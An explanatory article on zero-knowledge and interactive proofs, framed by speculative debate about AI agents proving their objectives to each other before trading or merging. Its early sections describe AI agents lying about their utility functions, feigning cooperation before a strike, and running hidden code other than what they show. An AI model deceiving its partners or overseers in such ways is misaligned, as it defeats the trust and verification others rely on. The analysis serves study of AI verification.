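# Zero-knowledge proofs and interactive verification of claims about an AI agent's objectives

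## Why would one AI agent need to prove its objectives to another?

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic procedure by which one party, the prover, convinces another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The verifier does not trust the prover. Cryptocurrencies use such proofs, usually for statements about numbers and computations. A few writers on artificial intelligence have suggested a more ambitious use, in which an AI agent proves a fact about its own goals or future behavior to another AI agent that has good reason to doubt its word.

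The suggestion comes from a speculative debate, held mostly on mailing lists and internet forums since about 2008, over how advanced AI systems with different goals would deal with one another. Participants tend to imagine two agents of roughly equal ability with no court or police force above them.

An agent's *objective* is what it is trying to achieve. An objective written as a function that scores outcomes is a *utility function*. An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. Agents with different objectives can act the same way. For example, a shopkeeper who values honesty and one who fears the inspector may give the same change.

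### Trading and merging

The standard illustration comes from Scott Alexander, in a passage reproduced in *Values handshakes* on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate took place. Humans have made an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy have made one that wants thumbtacks. If the two meet, they could fight, but each would risk annihilation and would spend resources on weapons that could have gone into paperclips or thumbtacks. The winner might end up so weak that a third party destroys it, and the loser might do something desperate before it is defeated. If both are very good predictors, they may also know who would win before the war begins, which leaves little reason to fight it.

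Instead of fighting, the paperclip AI and the thumbtack AI could sign a treaty and take half the universe each. Alexander thinks they would have a better option if they trusted each other. If both agree that the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of winning a war, each could rewrite itself into a successor, whose design they have agreed on, that pursues paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. The successor could put each resource to its best use without trading, and it would face outsiders as one power. Forum writers call this a values handshake, though "value merger" is a plainer name.

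Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a message to the SL4 mailing list, came at the idea from economics. Two corporations that want to cooperate can trade or merge. Trade costs them bargaining, contract enforcement and the deals they miss because each knows things that the other doesn't. A merger spares them some of this but brings agency costs, the standing expense of getting managers and staff to act for the owners rather than for themselves. Dai argued that AIs could merge without that standing expense. Two AIs with utility functions U₁ and U₂ could create a third that maximizes a weighted average,

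U = w·U₁ + (1 − w)·U₂,

and then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. There are no unruly employees to watch afterwards. Each parent only has to verify, while the new AI is under construction, that it really will try to maximize U. (Dai added that the successor would also average the parents' prior beliefs, so the parties have more than goals to agree on.)

If this is right, a society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one agent. Dai returned to the idea in 2019, in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, and argued that machines able to merge would have no use for the laws that protect human property. The economist Robin Hanson had hoped that future machines would use those same laws to keep the peace among themselves. Dai also warned that an AI whose makers can shut it down or alter it might be unable to merge with one whose makers cannot,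 which would put the more controllable design at a competitive disadvantage.

Maximising the weighted average doesn't necessarily give each parent a share of what it wants. Suppose that a kilogram of matter makes either a thousand paperclips or a thousand thumbtacks, and that each parent counts only its favourite item. With w = 0.6, the successor scores 600 points for a kilogram of paperclips and 400 for a kilogram of thumbtacks. It therefore never makes a thumbtack, and the thumbtack AI would be foolish to agree to the merger. To get a 60-40 mix, the parties have to add something else to the terms, perhaps a quota or a score that grows more slowly as either pile gets bigger. Within two months, Dai himself reported a problem with merger terms. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008) argues that two AIs that are rational by standard decision theory may refuse to merge into a successor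 that is rational in the same sense, yet agree to merge into one that isn't.

None of this rules out the proposal, but it means the terms of a merger depend closely on each party's utility function, and each party is the main source of information about its own.

### Why a statement is not enough

Dai's construction check covers the successor, but not whether the parent agents were honest with each other when they settled its goals. A parent can gain by lying at that stage even if the successor is built perfectly.

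Suppose a paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI are dividing 100 units of matter, each of which can make one paperclip or one thumbtack. They agree to choose the division that satisfies both equally on a scale from 0 to 100. The thumbtack AI secretly values paperclips too, half as much as thumbtacks. If it admits this, they make about 67 paperclips and 33 thumbtacks, and each AI scores about 67. If it claims not to value paperclips, they make 50 of each. The paperclip AI then scores 50, while the thumbtack AI scores 75, with 50 from thumbtacks and 25 from paperclips. Inspecting the successor they build to carry out the agreement won't reveal the lie, because the successor does exactly what they agreed.

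An agent can also lie more crudely, by exaggerating its military strength to get a larger weight in the merger, or by professing a wish to cooperate and then attacking. One participant in the LessWrong discussion *How could AIs see each other's source code?* argued that the best moment for a decisive strike may be just after the trusting partner has committed its resources to making paperclips.

Why can't the honest agent just say that it is honest? A listener who reasons by Bayes' rule updates as follows:

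odds of honesty after the statement = odds before × P(statement | honest) / P(statement | dishonest).

If an agent can lie without penalty and benefits from being believed, a dishonest agent will make the same statement as an honest one, so the statement doesn't change the odds that the agent is honest. Game theorists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that anyone can make without penalty, whether true or false. Cheap talk can carry information when speaker and listener want mostly the same thing, but two strangers can't assume that they do.

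A record of honesty helps somewhat, but Anni Leskelä, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research institute, doubts that it helps enough. In *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* (2020), she argues that where the stakes grow over time, most agents would prefer to be honest early on, whatever they intend to do later. In a contest for expansion, the later rounds may also be when one player can wipe out the other, and that player would then have no future reputation to protect. A commenter replied that if early honesty is weak evidence, fewer schemers will bother to fake it, which makes it stronger evidence, until the two effects balance. This seems right, but the balance could easily settle at a level of trust that is enough for small trades and far too low for handing over everything one owns.

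### Why an agent would not show everything

The obvious way for an agent to get others to believe it is to disclose its source code or, if it is a neural network, its weights (the numbers that determine what the network computes). Much of the early debate assumed some exchange of this kind.

*Zero-Knowledge Cooperation*, another LessWrong post, explains why a prudent agent would hesitate to reveal its code. Refusing to give in to threats is generally a good policy, since it discourages people from making them. But an agent with this policy probably has a limit. If someone credibly threatens to destroy the planet unless it pays £100, it should pay. Ideally, the agent would have a reputation for never giving in, but would quietly give in when the stakes were high enough. Anyone who can read its code can find the limit and make a threat just above it. Less dramatic details can be exploited too.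 If an agent thinks for a fixed number of steps and then acts, a rival who knows the number can set it a problem slightly too complicated to finish.

Bargaining gives a further reason. If fighting the 60-40 war would reduce each side's expected share by 10 points, war is worth 50 to the paperclip AI and 30 to the thumbtack AI. Both do better with any peaceful deal that gives the thumbtack AI between 30 and 50. A paperclip AI that knows the thumbtack AI would settle for 31 has no reason to offer 40.

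An agent that reveals its code to prove its objectives also risks having the code stolen. The code may be the most valuable thing the agent has, and a rival with a full copy could run it, alter it to serve other ends, or use it to rehearse attacks. Companies already have a milder version of this worry when a regulator or customer wants to inspect a product whose design they would rather keep secret.

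The agent therefore wants others to believe something about it without learning everything about it. These aims conflict only if disclosure is the only way to be believed. The claim it needs to prove is usually quite narrow, such as "my policy carries out the agreed division whenever yours does" or "my utility function assigns no value to your destruction". In the simplest form of the proposal, the agent proves that the claim is true of its concealed code, and the partner learns nothing else about the code, including when the agent would give in or what its fallback positions are.

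Even a perfect proof of this kind is not automatically a *binding promise*, meaning a restriction on an agent's own future conduct that others can rely on. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* uses the classic example of a driver in a game of chicken who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car. Proving a fact about an agent's current policy gives others little assurance if the agent can rewrite itself soon afterwards. Leskelä also concedes that an agent could describe its intentions accurately and still mislead others by not mentioning something it knows, or a process it started earlier that now runs without it.

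Other agents may also doubt that an agent is running the code it shows them. It could write a cooperative program, let everyone inspect it, and run something else. Hiding the code behind a proof does not solve this problem. Dai partly acknowledged it in his 2008 message, where he remarked that checking a new AI during its construction seems "much easier" than verifying what an existing one is running. The joint construction he preferred, in which the parties watch one another build the successor, is partly a way around the problem. Sending someone a link to a code repository is easy, but the opening post of *How could AIs see each other's source code?* raises the question of what further information would convince the recipient that the sender runs that code, now or in the future.

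### Whether the agents could read each other at all

The assumption so far has been that reading an agent's code would reveal its objective. Leskelä thinks this assumption comes from an earlier picture of AI. Early writers on AI safety often expected advanced systems to be built on a deep theory of intelligence. Such systems might have elegant designs, with goals stated compactly and formally, and "checking each other's source code" was a convenient shorthand for the transparency they would have. Merging utility functions makes good sense for agents like that.

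AI progress has mostly come from training big systems in large, complex environments, without much insight into how the resulting cognition works. If the most capable systems are built the same way, they may be as messy and opaque as human brains. Leskelä suspects they could be even worse than humans at establishing trust. Humans share an evolutionary history and have strong adaptations for social life, while two AIs from different laboratories might share neither architecture nor background. An AI may be unable to understand another's internals even if it is the more intelligent of the two. No human can look at a snapshot of a salamander's brain and predict what the animal will do next, and attempts to do this even for the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, have mostly failed.

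Jonathan Paulson made the same complaint more bluntly in *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* (2023). He compared the idea of AIs cooperating by reading each other's code to that of humans cooperating by looking at each other's MRI scans. He also didn't think AIs could run copies of each other in a sealed test environment, since they would find it as hard as humans do to contain and test a capable AI. Dai replied that AIs without explicit utility functions could still negotiate and jointly build a successor whose values were a compromise. Even if they could, each would want to know the other's real objectives before agreeing to the compromise.

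Leskelä suggests that AI agents could become less opaque over time. Superhuman agents might understand the foundations of intelligence better than human researchers do and redesign themselves to be easier to understand, motivated by the gains from trade. Very capable agents would then be unable to make themselves believed at first, but the problem would ease later. However, she cautions that an agent may have tampered with its surroundings before making itself legible, and ruling that out would take a lot of resources. She is also wary of relying on piece-by-piece checks of a modular mind, because an agent could use a trustworthy module for underhanded purposes.

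A commenter on Leskelä's forum post thought that a very large neural network might well be able to verify another's commitments, because scrutiny may turn out to be easier than concealment. The commenter also doubted the worm example, since biologists have the worm's wiring diagram but apparently not the strengths of its connections, which they would need to run the network. This objection is fair, because an AI that has another AI's weights can run it on any input.

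One participant in the source-code discussion compared verification to airport security. A checkpoint only has to make smuggling hard enough that travellers are better off leaving contraband at home, even if some smugglers are cleverer than its designers. An opponent replied that a smuggler who gets caught goes to jail, whereas an agent that misjudges a rival superintelligence may cease to exist. Agents would therefore need a much more reliable check than airports do before staking everything on it.

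Leskelä compares the effort it takes to hide one's intentions carefully with the effort it takes to detect the hiding from an agent's behaviour and history. Nobody in these exchanges had measured either. A proof would change the comparison, since the prover would have to supply the evidence and the verifier would no longer have to infer the prover's intentions. But the prover may also be a large neural network, and it may understand its own objective no better than its partner does.

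## How can a proof convince someone and reveal nothing else?

The simplest way to prove that a sudoku has a solution is to show someone the solution. Computer scientists call this kind of evidence a *witness*, meaning information that may be very hard to find but lets anyone who has it confirm a claim quickly. Showing the witness to the verifier proves the claim but also reveals the witness. If an agent makes a claim about its own code, the obvious witness is the code, so this kind of proof would reveal it.

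In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) found a way to prove a claim without handing over the witness. They contrasted proofs written down in a book with proofs explained in class. Someone writing a book has to answer every possible question in advance, while a lecturer can wait to hear what the students ask. In an interactive proof, the verifier asks randomly chosen questions and accepts a tiny chance of error.

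### Interactive proofs

One of their examples uses squares modulo x. A number y is a square modulo x if y and the square of some whole number leave the same remainder when divided by x. For example, 2 is a square modulo 7 because 3 × 3 = 9 leaves a remainder of 2. No whole number's square leaves a remainder of 3, so 3 is not a square modulo 7. If x is the product of two very large primes, nobody knows a fast general way to tell squares from non-squares without knowing the primes.

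Suppose a prover knows the prime factors of x and wants to convince a verifier, without revealing those factors, that y is not a square modulo x. The verifier privately picks a random number z and tosses a coin. It then sends the prover the remainder after dividing by x, using z² for heads and y·z² for tails. The prover has to say how the coin landed.

If y is not a square, then z² is a square and y·z² is not, so a prover who knows the primes can always tell which one was sent. If y is a square, both messages are random squares and reveal nothing about the coin flip. A lying prover can then only guess, and will guess right twenty times in a row about once in a million attempts.

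The exact definition below follows the paper's journal version, *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989). Let L be the set of all true statements of some kind, and let |s| be the length of a statement s. A prover P and a verifier V form an *interactive proof system* for L if the number of steps V takes grows no faster than a fixed power of |s| and the following two conditions hold for every constant k and all sufficiently long s.

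*Completeness*: if s is in L, then Pr(V accepts after talking to P) ≥ 1 − |s|^(−k).

*Soundness*: if s is not in L, then for every prover P\*, Pr(V accepts after talking to P\*) ≤ |s|^(−k).

The soundness condition covers every possible prover P\*, including one with unlimited computing power. The verifier only has to trust that its own coin flips are random, and doesn't need to know anything about the prover's program or character. It can repeat the exchange until the chance of error is small enough.

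### What it means to learn nothing

An honest verifier learns nothing from the coin game except that y is not a square. The verifier tossed the coin, so it knew each correct answer before the prover gave it.

A dishonest verifier can learn more by skipping the coin and sending a number of its choice, such as 42. It learns from the prover's reply whether 42 is a square modulo x, which it may have been unable to work out itself. An agent answering a rival's questions about its code would face the same danger, since the rival could replace the random questions with ones whose answers it wants. Goldwasser and colleagues fixed the coin game by making the verifier first show that it built its number as instructed. They also defined secrecy to cover every verifier, including dishonest ones.

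The definition relies on an imaginary forger called a *simulator*. Let the verifier's *view* be everything it sees during the exchange, namely its own random choices and all the messages. A proof is *zero-knowledge* if, for every efficient verifier strategy V\*, there is an efficient program M, the simulator, such that

M(s) ≈ View of V\* when it talks to P about s, for every true statement s.

The simulator gets the statement but not the witness, and it never talks to the prover. The sign ≈ means no efficient test can tell the simulator's forgeries from real views. So whatever the verifier could work out from the conversation, it could also have worked out from a forgery it made by running the simulator itself. This standard version is *computational* zero knowledge. In *perfect* zero knowledge, forgeries and real views have exactly the same probability distribution. *Statistical* zero knowledge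 allows a difference too small to detect from a reasonable number of samples, even with unlimited computing.

The 1985 paper illustrates this with a reporter deciding whether to phone a police officer about a crime. If the reporter, working alone, can write just the kind of conversation the two of them would have, there is no point in calling.

The conversation can convince the verifier even though anyone could forge a transcript of it, because a forger can work in a different order. The simulator can choose the question first and then prepare a message that fits, whereas a live prover has to send its message before it hears the question. The verifier is convinced because it was there and chose the questions itself. A recording would prove nothing to a third party, who can't rule out that the prover and verifier agreed on the questions in advance.

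The definition also allows the verifier to have any prior information, so the guarantee holds even against a partner who has been collecting facts about the prover for years. But zero knowledge doesn't hide the claim itself. An agent that proves "I would accept any share above 30" reveals the number it most needed to hide.

### The three-colouring protocol

The early examples were all about number theory, and it was not obvious how widely the idea applied. In *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (1991), Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson extended it to a very wide range of claims using the problem of three-colouring a graph. A graph is a set of points with lines, called edges, joining some of them. A three-colouring gives each point one of three colours so that no edge joins two points of the same colour. A three-colouring of a large graph can be extremely hard to find, but it is easy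 to check.

Goldreich and colleagues first describe their protocol with locked boxes. The digital equivalent of a locked box is a *cryptographic commitment*, a short value that the prover publishes to fix hidden data. It must hide the data until the prover opens it and prevent the prover from changing the data in the meantime.

*Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2026) gives a simple way to commit to a single bit. The scheme uses a large prime p for which q = 2p + 1 is also prime, and two random squares g and h modulo q, neither equal to 1. The prover chooses a random exponent r, then publishes g^r modulo q to commit to 0, or h^r modulo q to commit to 1. To open the commitment, it reveals the bit and r.

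With q = 23, g = 2 and h = 3, suppose the prover publishes 9. This could be 2⁵ = 32, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 23, or 3² = 9. The number fits both bits equally well, so the verifier learns nothing about the bit from it. A cheating prover who knew both exponents could open the commitment either way. Anyone can find both exponents when the numbers are this small, but nobody knows a feasible way to do so with very large primes, provided the prover did not help choose g and h.

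With commitments in place of boxes, each round of the three-colouring protocol has four steps:

1. The prover takes its secret colouring and shuffles the names of the colours at random, so that, say, all the red points become blue and all the blue ones green. It commits to the new colour of each point separately and sends the commitments to the verifier.
2. The verifier picks an edge at random.
3. The prover opens the commitments for the two points at the ends of that edge.
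4. The verifier checks that the openings match the commitments and show two different colours. If they don't, it rejects the claim.

They then start again with a fresh shuffle. Without reshuffling, the verifier could collect two colours per round until it had the whole colouring. Because of the shuffle, the verifier sees only two different colours picked at random, which it already knew it would see if the claim was true.

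If the graph has no three-colouring, then whatever the prover commits to, at least one edge is bad. With m edges, the verifier picks a bad one with probability of at least 1/m in each round. For a graph with 100 edges, a cheating prover therefore survives 2,000 rounds with a probability of at most

0.99^2000 ≈ 0.0000000019,

or about 2 in a billion. Goldreich and colleagues use m² rounds, here 10,000, which brings the probability below 1 in 10⁴³.

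The simulator for this protocol guesses which edge the verifier will pick, commits to two different random colours at that edge's ends, and commits to arbitrary values at every other vertex. If the verifier picks that edge, the simulator opens the two commitments and keeps the round. If not, it deletes the round, resets the verifier and tries again. It guesses right about once in 100 attempts, so it can forge 2,000 rounds in about 200,000 attempts, which a computer can do quickly.

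The forgery passes only as long as nobody can look inside the unopened commitments, which contain junk where a real prover's would contain a colouring. Goldreich and colleagues commit using an encryption scheme in which each encrypted message has only one decryption. No prover, however powerful, can change its colours afterwards, but a verifier that breaks the encryption can read the colouring. With the g-and-h commitments, the verifier bears the risk instead, because a prover that can compute the missing exponents can cheat. Even a verifier with unlimited computing power learns nothing from these commitments. Cryptographers call a proof an *argument* if it is sound only against provers that cannot break a stated assumption, as is the case here. Which risk is worse depends on how much computing power each side has.

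### From colourings to programs

The protocol matters beyond graph colouring because three-colouring is *NP-complete*. NP is the class of claims that a computer can check quickly given a short witness. A computer can mechanically convert any such claim into a graph that has a three-colouring exactly when the claim is true.

Three points joined in a triangle must all have different colours, which we can call True, False and Spare. Any other point joined to the Spare point has to be True or False, so it can stand for one bit. Two such points joined to each other must be opposites, which gives the logical operation NOT. Slightly larger arrangements give AND and OR. With enough of these arrangements, the graph can represent every step a computer takes when it checks a witness.

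The same translation turns the witness into a colouring, so a prover that has the witness needs only ordinary computing time. Goldreich and colleagues conclude that if secure encryption exists, every claim in NP has a zero-knowledge proof.

An agent could use this to prove that the code inside a commitment cooperates when it receives a particular message. The witness is the code and the random numbers the agent used to commit to it. Checking the witness means opening the commitment and running the code. Translating this check into an actual graph would be very inefficient, so practical systems, including those for neural networks, use more efficient translations.

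A partner would much rather know that the agent never defects, whatever message it receives, than have a promise about a single message. If a program defects on some input, that input is a short witness to the fact, but there may be no short witness that a program never defects. One could run the program on every input, but there are about 10³⁰ possible inputs of just 100 bits.

### Proving that a program never defects

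Interaction also helps here. The *sum-check protocol* treats the claim as one about counting, namely that the number of inputs on which this program defects is zero.

Suppose a program has three yes-or-no inputs, where 1 means yes: x₁ is "a treaty is in force", x₂ is "the partner is weaker" and x₃ is "nobody is watching". Defection is a candidate action only if all three are 1, but a final test blocks it if a treaty is in force. The program never defects, because defection is only a candidate when there is a treaty.

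To turn the program into algebra, replace AND with multiplication and NOT with subtraction from 1. This gives

g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₁ · x₂ · x₃ · (1 − x₁),

which is 1 if the program defects and 0 if it doesn't. The prover claims that the values of g on the eight possible inputs add up to 0. With only eight inputs the verifier could check them all, but the method below also works with hundreds of variables.

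The verifier uses the fact that g is also defined for numbers other than 0 and 1. In the real protocol, all arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime, such as 2³¹ − 1 (about 2.1 billion), and the verifier picks its numbers at random from that whole range. The example here uses small numbers to make the steps easier to follow.

In the first round, the prover leaves x₁ as an unknown X, sums g over the four settings of x₂ and x₃, and sends the result, s₁(X) = X(1 − X). The verifier checks that s₁(0) + s₁(1) = 0, as claimed. It then picks a random number, say 5, and computes s₁(5) = −20. The prover must now show that with x₁ fixed at 5, the sum over x₂ and x₃ is −20.

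In the second round, the prover leaves x₂ unknown and sends s₂(X) = −20X. The verifier checks that s₂(0) + s₂(1) = −20 and picks 3, which gives −60. In the third round, the prover sends s₃(X) = −60X. The verifier checks that s₃(0) + s₃(1) = −60 and picks 7, which gives −420. No unknowns are left, so the verifier can put its three numbers into g itself. It gets 5 · 3 · 7 · (1 − 5) = −420, which matches s₃(7), so it accepts.

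Now suppose the programmer left out the final test. Then g = x₁ · x₂ · x₃, and the program defects on one of the eight inputs. The honest first message would be s₁(X) = X, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 1, but the prover has claimed 0. To pass the check, it has to send a different straight line, such as 1 − 2X, whose values at 0 and 1 do add up to 0. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point. If the verifier picks 5, the false line gives −9 and the true one gives 5, so the prover begins the second round with another false claim. Unless the verifier happens to pick the number where the lines meet in one of the rounds, the prover's claim remains false until the verifier computes g for itself and finds that the values don't match. Over three rounds, the prover has at most 3 chances in 2.1 billion of avoiding detection.

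In general, if g has n variables and no variable appears to a power higher than d, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most nd/p, where p is the prime. For a program with 100 yes-or-no inputs, the verifier reads 100 short messages and evaluates g once, while a direct check would take about 10³⁰ runs of the program. The prover may have to do far more work than the verifier, because it must compute the sums.

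The sum-check protocol by itself hides nothing, because the verifier has to know g. But a prover can commit to its messages and then prove in zero knowledge that they would have passed the checks. If the program is also secret, the last evaluation has to refer to a commitment to the program. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a general result that every claim with an interactive proof also has a zero-knowledge proof.

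The discovery was a surprise. Results from 1987, listed in the timeline in *Lecture Notes 22* from a university course, had suggested that interactive proofs might not be much more powerful than ordinary ones. Then, on 13 December 1989, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan announced a protocol for a problem about matrices. Lowd explains in notes for another course that this result implies every counting claim of the kind above has an interactive proof.

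Thirteen days later, Adi Shamir went further, proving that the claims with interactive proofs are exactly those a computer can settle with memory bounded by a power of the claim's length, however long it takes (*IP = PSPACE*, Shamir 1992). This extended interactive proofs to claims about strategy, such as "over hundreds of moves, I can answer each move my partner makes, whatever it is, in a way that ensures neither of us attacks".

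The theorem also limits interactive proofs to claims that a computer with that much memory could settle by itself. Rutgers University's *Complexity of Computation Lecture 16* (2007) explains that such a computer can always work out how likely the verifier is to accept. Interactive proofs therefore can't, in general, establish what a program will do if it may run forever with unlimited memory.

### Doing without the conversation

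All these protocols require the verifier to ask questions live. In 1986, Shamir and Amos Fiat proposed a method, now called the Fiat–Shamir transform, in which the prover generates the questions itself by applying a hash function to the messages it has produced so far. A hash function turns any file into a short number that nobody can predict without computing it.

In the three-colouring protocol, the prover would commit to all its shuffled colourings at once, hash the commitments, and use the result to decide which edge to open in each colouring. If the prover alters even one commitment to try to get easier edges, all the selected edges change. The prover can put everything in a single file for anyone to check.

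The change makes cheating easier because a prover working alone can discard a failed attempt and start again, whereas a live verifier rejects a cheat at its first failure. If each attempt has a 2 in a billion chance of success, the prover needs about 500 million attempts on average, which a computer can easily make. The 2,000 rounds that were enough with a live verifier are now too few, though 10,000 would still be safe. The result is also only an argument, because its soundness depends on the hash function behaving as if it were random. And because the file convinces anyone who reads it, an agent that sends one to a partner can't stop the partner from passing it on.

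Oded Goldreich and Yair Oren proved in 1994 that, without shared random data that both sides trust, a zero-knowledge proof cannot be a single message and still be as certain as ordinary mathematics, where no false claim has an acceptable proof. The only exceptions are claims that the verifier could settle alone. The simulator can forge proofs of true claims without the witness, so if a single message were enough, the verifier could run the simulator on any claim and check the forgery. The forgery would pass exactly when the claim was true, so the verifier could find out the truth without a prover.

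In *Gödel in Cryptography*, Ilango (2025) gets around this barrier by relaxing the definition of zero knowledge. His "effectively zero-knowledge" proofs have no simulator, but he requires that this fact have no reasonably short proof in a chosen system of axioms, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics.

The construction uses a logical formula F that has no solution, although any proof of this from the chosen axioms would be impractically long. (Gödel showed in 1931 that any given set of axioms cannot prove some truths. F is related to these truths because it corresponds to the statement that another proof system is consistent.) To prove a claim, the prover sends a proof that "either my claim is true or F has a solution", using a known kind of one-message proof that does not reveal which half the prover had a witness for.

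Since F has no solution, the claim must be true, and even a prover with unlimited computing power cannot prove a false claim. For secrecy, suppose F did have a solution. Anyone who knew it could produce proofs that look just like the prover's without knowing the prover's secret, and would therefore be a simulator. Ruling out a simulator would require proving that F has no solution, and the axioms allow no short proof of this.

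This protects against a wide class of attacks. Suppose the axioms yield a short proof that any scheme with a simulator resists a certain attack, and suppose we can test the attack by running it. If the attack worked, adding a record of the successful run to that proof would give a short proof that the scheme has no simulator. No such proof exists, so the attack fails.

In exchange, Ilango gives up any guarantee against attacks that nobody can test in this way, and the recipient can still show the proof to others. The result also depends on three unproven assumptions, which he considers very plausible: that efficient algorithms gain nothing essential from randomness, that one-message proofs of the required kind exist, and that no single proof system is about as good as every other at giving short proofs. The verifier also has to believe, on grounds other than a short proof from the chosen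 axioms, that F has no solution. Ilango describes a concrete scheme for ZFC, but its security is a conjecture.

Amit Sahai, a cryptographer at the University of California, Los Angeles who was not involved in the work, called it the most creative and consequential paper on zero-knowledge proofs in at least a decade, according to Scientific American's *How ‘effectively zero-knowledge’ proofs could transform cryptography*. The method might be of some use to two AIs that share no history, because they could prove claims to each other without first agreeing on a source of trusted random data.

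A one-message proof may still be very long if the witness is a huge program. A *succinct argument* is much shorter than the witness and, in the most useful versions, much quicker to check than the original computation. In one common design, the prover writes out the whole computation in a redundant code, in which a single false step would spoil a large fraction of the entries. The prover then commits to all the entries and opens a few that the verifier, or a hash function, picks at random.

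To commit to a million entries, the prover hashes them in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one value is left. It can then open any entry by revealing about twenty hashes. *Universally Composable SNARKs with Transparent Setup without Programmable Random Oracle* describes proofs whose size grows logarithmically with the witness, so doubling the witness adds a roughly fixed amount to the proof. Proofs this short for general claims have to be arguments, which means that convincing proofs of false claims exist and the verifier relies on them being too hard to find.

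### Committing to the code first

Two agents that deal with each other over time will need more than one proof, and the proofs need to be about the same code. Otherwise an agent could prove that one program is peaceful and then justify its actions with a different program.

Canetti and colleagues solve a problem of this form in economics. A seller wants to fix the rules of a sale in advance without disclosing them, perhaps because a rival could infer its costs from its prices. It could entrust the rules to a mediator, but the mediator might leak them, as Goethe's lawyer did when he told a publisher Goethe's secret minimum price for a poem. Canetti and colleagues' scheme needs no mediator. The seller publishes a commitment to the rules, along with a zero-knowledge proof that they have the properties buyers care about, for instance that no buyer can gain by lying about what the item is worth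 to them. After the buyer makes an offer, the seller announces the outcome and proves in zero knowledge that it follows from the committed rules.

Suppose the rule is just a secret price of 6, which is 110 in binary, and the buyer offers 2. The seller could prove that the offer is too low by opening its commitment to the first bit, which shows that the price is at least 4. But the buyer would then also learn that the price isn't 3. If the seller instead gave a zero-knowledge proof that the price is above 2, the buyer would learn nothing else about it.

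An agent can follow the same pattern with its code. It publishes a commitment C to the code once and can then prove that the code inside C has some agreed property. After each decision, it can also prove that this code, given the agent's observations, produces the action the agent took. Commitments like the g-and-h kind are compatible with any code, so the agent has to prove that it *knows* suitable code that opens C, not just that such code exists. Cryptographers have protocols for this.

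Canetti and colleagues define secrecy here with a guessing game. An observer sees two runs of the protocol with the same offers and outcomes but different hidden rules, and has to say which run used which rules. The rules count as secret if an observer with plausible computing power is right with probability at most ½ + ε, where the designers can make ε as small as they like.

A cryptographic commitment is different from what economists call commitment, which is closer to a binding promise. But when a seller cryptographically commits to hidden rules, the commitment can also work as a binding promise, because a seller who breaks the rules cannot produce the final proof. Everyone can then see the breach, and someone can punish it. Two AI agents with no court above them would have to punish a breach themselves, and they could do so only if they were still able to after it happened.

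## Is checking a claim easier than producing it, even against an equal?

An agent that has committed to its code still has to prove claims about that code, and its partner has to check the proofs. Supporters of such schemes often rely on the principle that checking an answer takes less work than finding it. If they are right, an agent can check a partner at least as capable as itself without redoing all the partner's work.

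### Checking a matrix product

Rūsiņš Freivalds found a very clear case in the 1970s where checking an answer is easier than producing it. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices (tables of numbers) by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications, because each of the million entries in the answer is a sum of 1,000 products. Faster methods exist, but no known method takes as little computation as Freivalds' way of checking the answer.

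Suppose a prover claims that A times B equals C. The verifier picks a column r of 1,000 random numbers, multiplies B by r and then A by the result, and separately multiplies C by r. If C is correct, the two answers match. Each of the three steps takes a million multiplications, so the check takes about 3 million instead of a billion.

For example, let the rows of A be (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the rows of B be (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the prover reports 51 in place of 50. The verifier picks r = (2, 3). Multiplying B by r gives (28, 38), and multiplying A by the result gives (104, 236). Multiplying the prover's C by r gives (104, 239) instead, so the verifier rejects C.

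A wrong answer can pass only by luck. Whatever the other numbers in r are, at most one value of the number that multiplies a wrong entry of C makes the errors in that row cancel out. If the verifier works modulo the prime 2³¹ − 1, as in the sum-check protocol, the chance of picking that value is about 1 in 2.1 billion. Freivalds' original version uses only 0s and 1s in r and catches an error at least half the time, so the verifier repeats the check to make a miss less likely.

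The prover must hand over C before it learns r, because a prover that knew r could easily find a wrong matrix that gives the right answer for that one column.

The same trick can speed up checking longer computations. *Proof of work certificates for high complexity*, a set of slides, applies it to the determinant, a single number calculated from a matrix. The prover records every matrix product it computes. The verifier then reruns the calculation, but uses random columns to check the recorded products instead of multiplying the matrices itself.

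### Claims about every input

The gap between checking and proving is even wider when an agent claims that its policy never defects. The sum-check protocol from the previous section lets the verifier check this *universal claim*, a claim about every input in a set, in a few short rounds. The difficulty is for the honest prover, who has to compute sums with 2ⁿ terms when there are n yes-or-no inputs. In the lecture slides *ZK Proofs*, Katz asks students to think of the prover as all-powerful for the time being.

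With n = 30, the prover adds up about a billion terms, which a computer can do. With n = 300, it has to add up about 2 × 10⁹⁰ terms. A machine doing a billion billion steps every second since the Big Bang would have done about 4 × 10³⁵ steps. Three hundred bits is about 38 characters of plain text, shorter than most messages one agent might send another.

A better protocol would not spare the prover this work in general. Suppose some protocol let an honest prover handle every claim of this kind in a feasible number of steps, using only the program itself. Anyone could then run both the prover and the verifier and learn whether the program ever defects. Whether a program has any input that makes it defect is an NP-complete question, so the protocol would give a fast way to settle every question in NP, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

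The verifier may be able to check a proof that no prover has enough computing power to produce. Greater intelligence helps only if the agent can find structure in the program that makes the exhaustive sum unnecessary.

### Proofs that both sides can afford

In *Delegating Computation* (2017), the full version of a 2008 paper, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum asked which claims have proofs that are efficient for both the prover and the verifier. Their motivating case was a weak computer that delegates a calculation to a strong one. For instance, volunteers who search radio recordings for signs of alien life could skip the work and report that they found nothing. The honest prover should need only a reasonable amount of time to prove its result, and the verifier should need much less time than the calculation itself takes. Researchers call such proofs *doubly efficient*.

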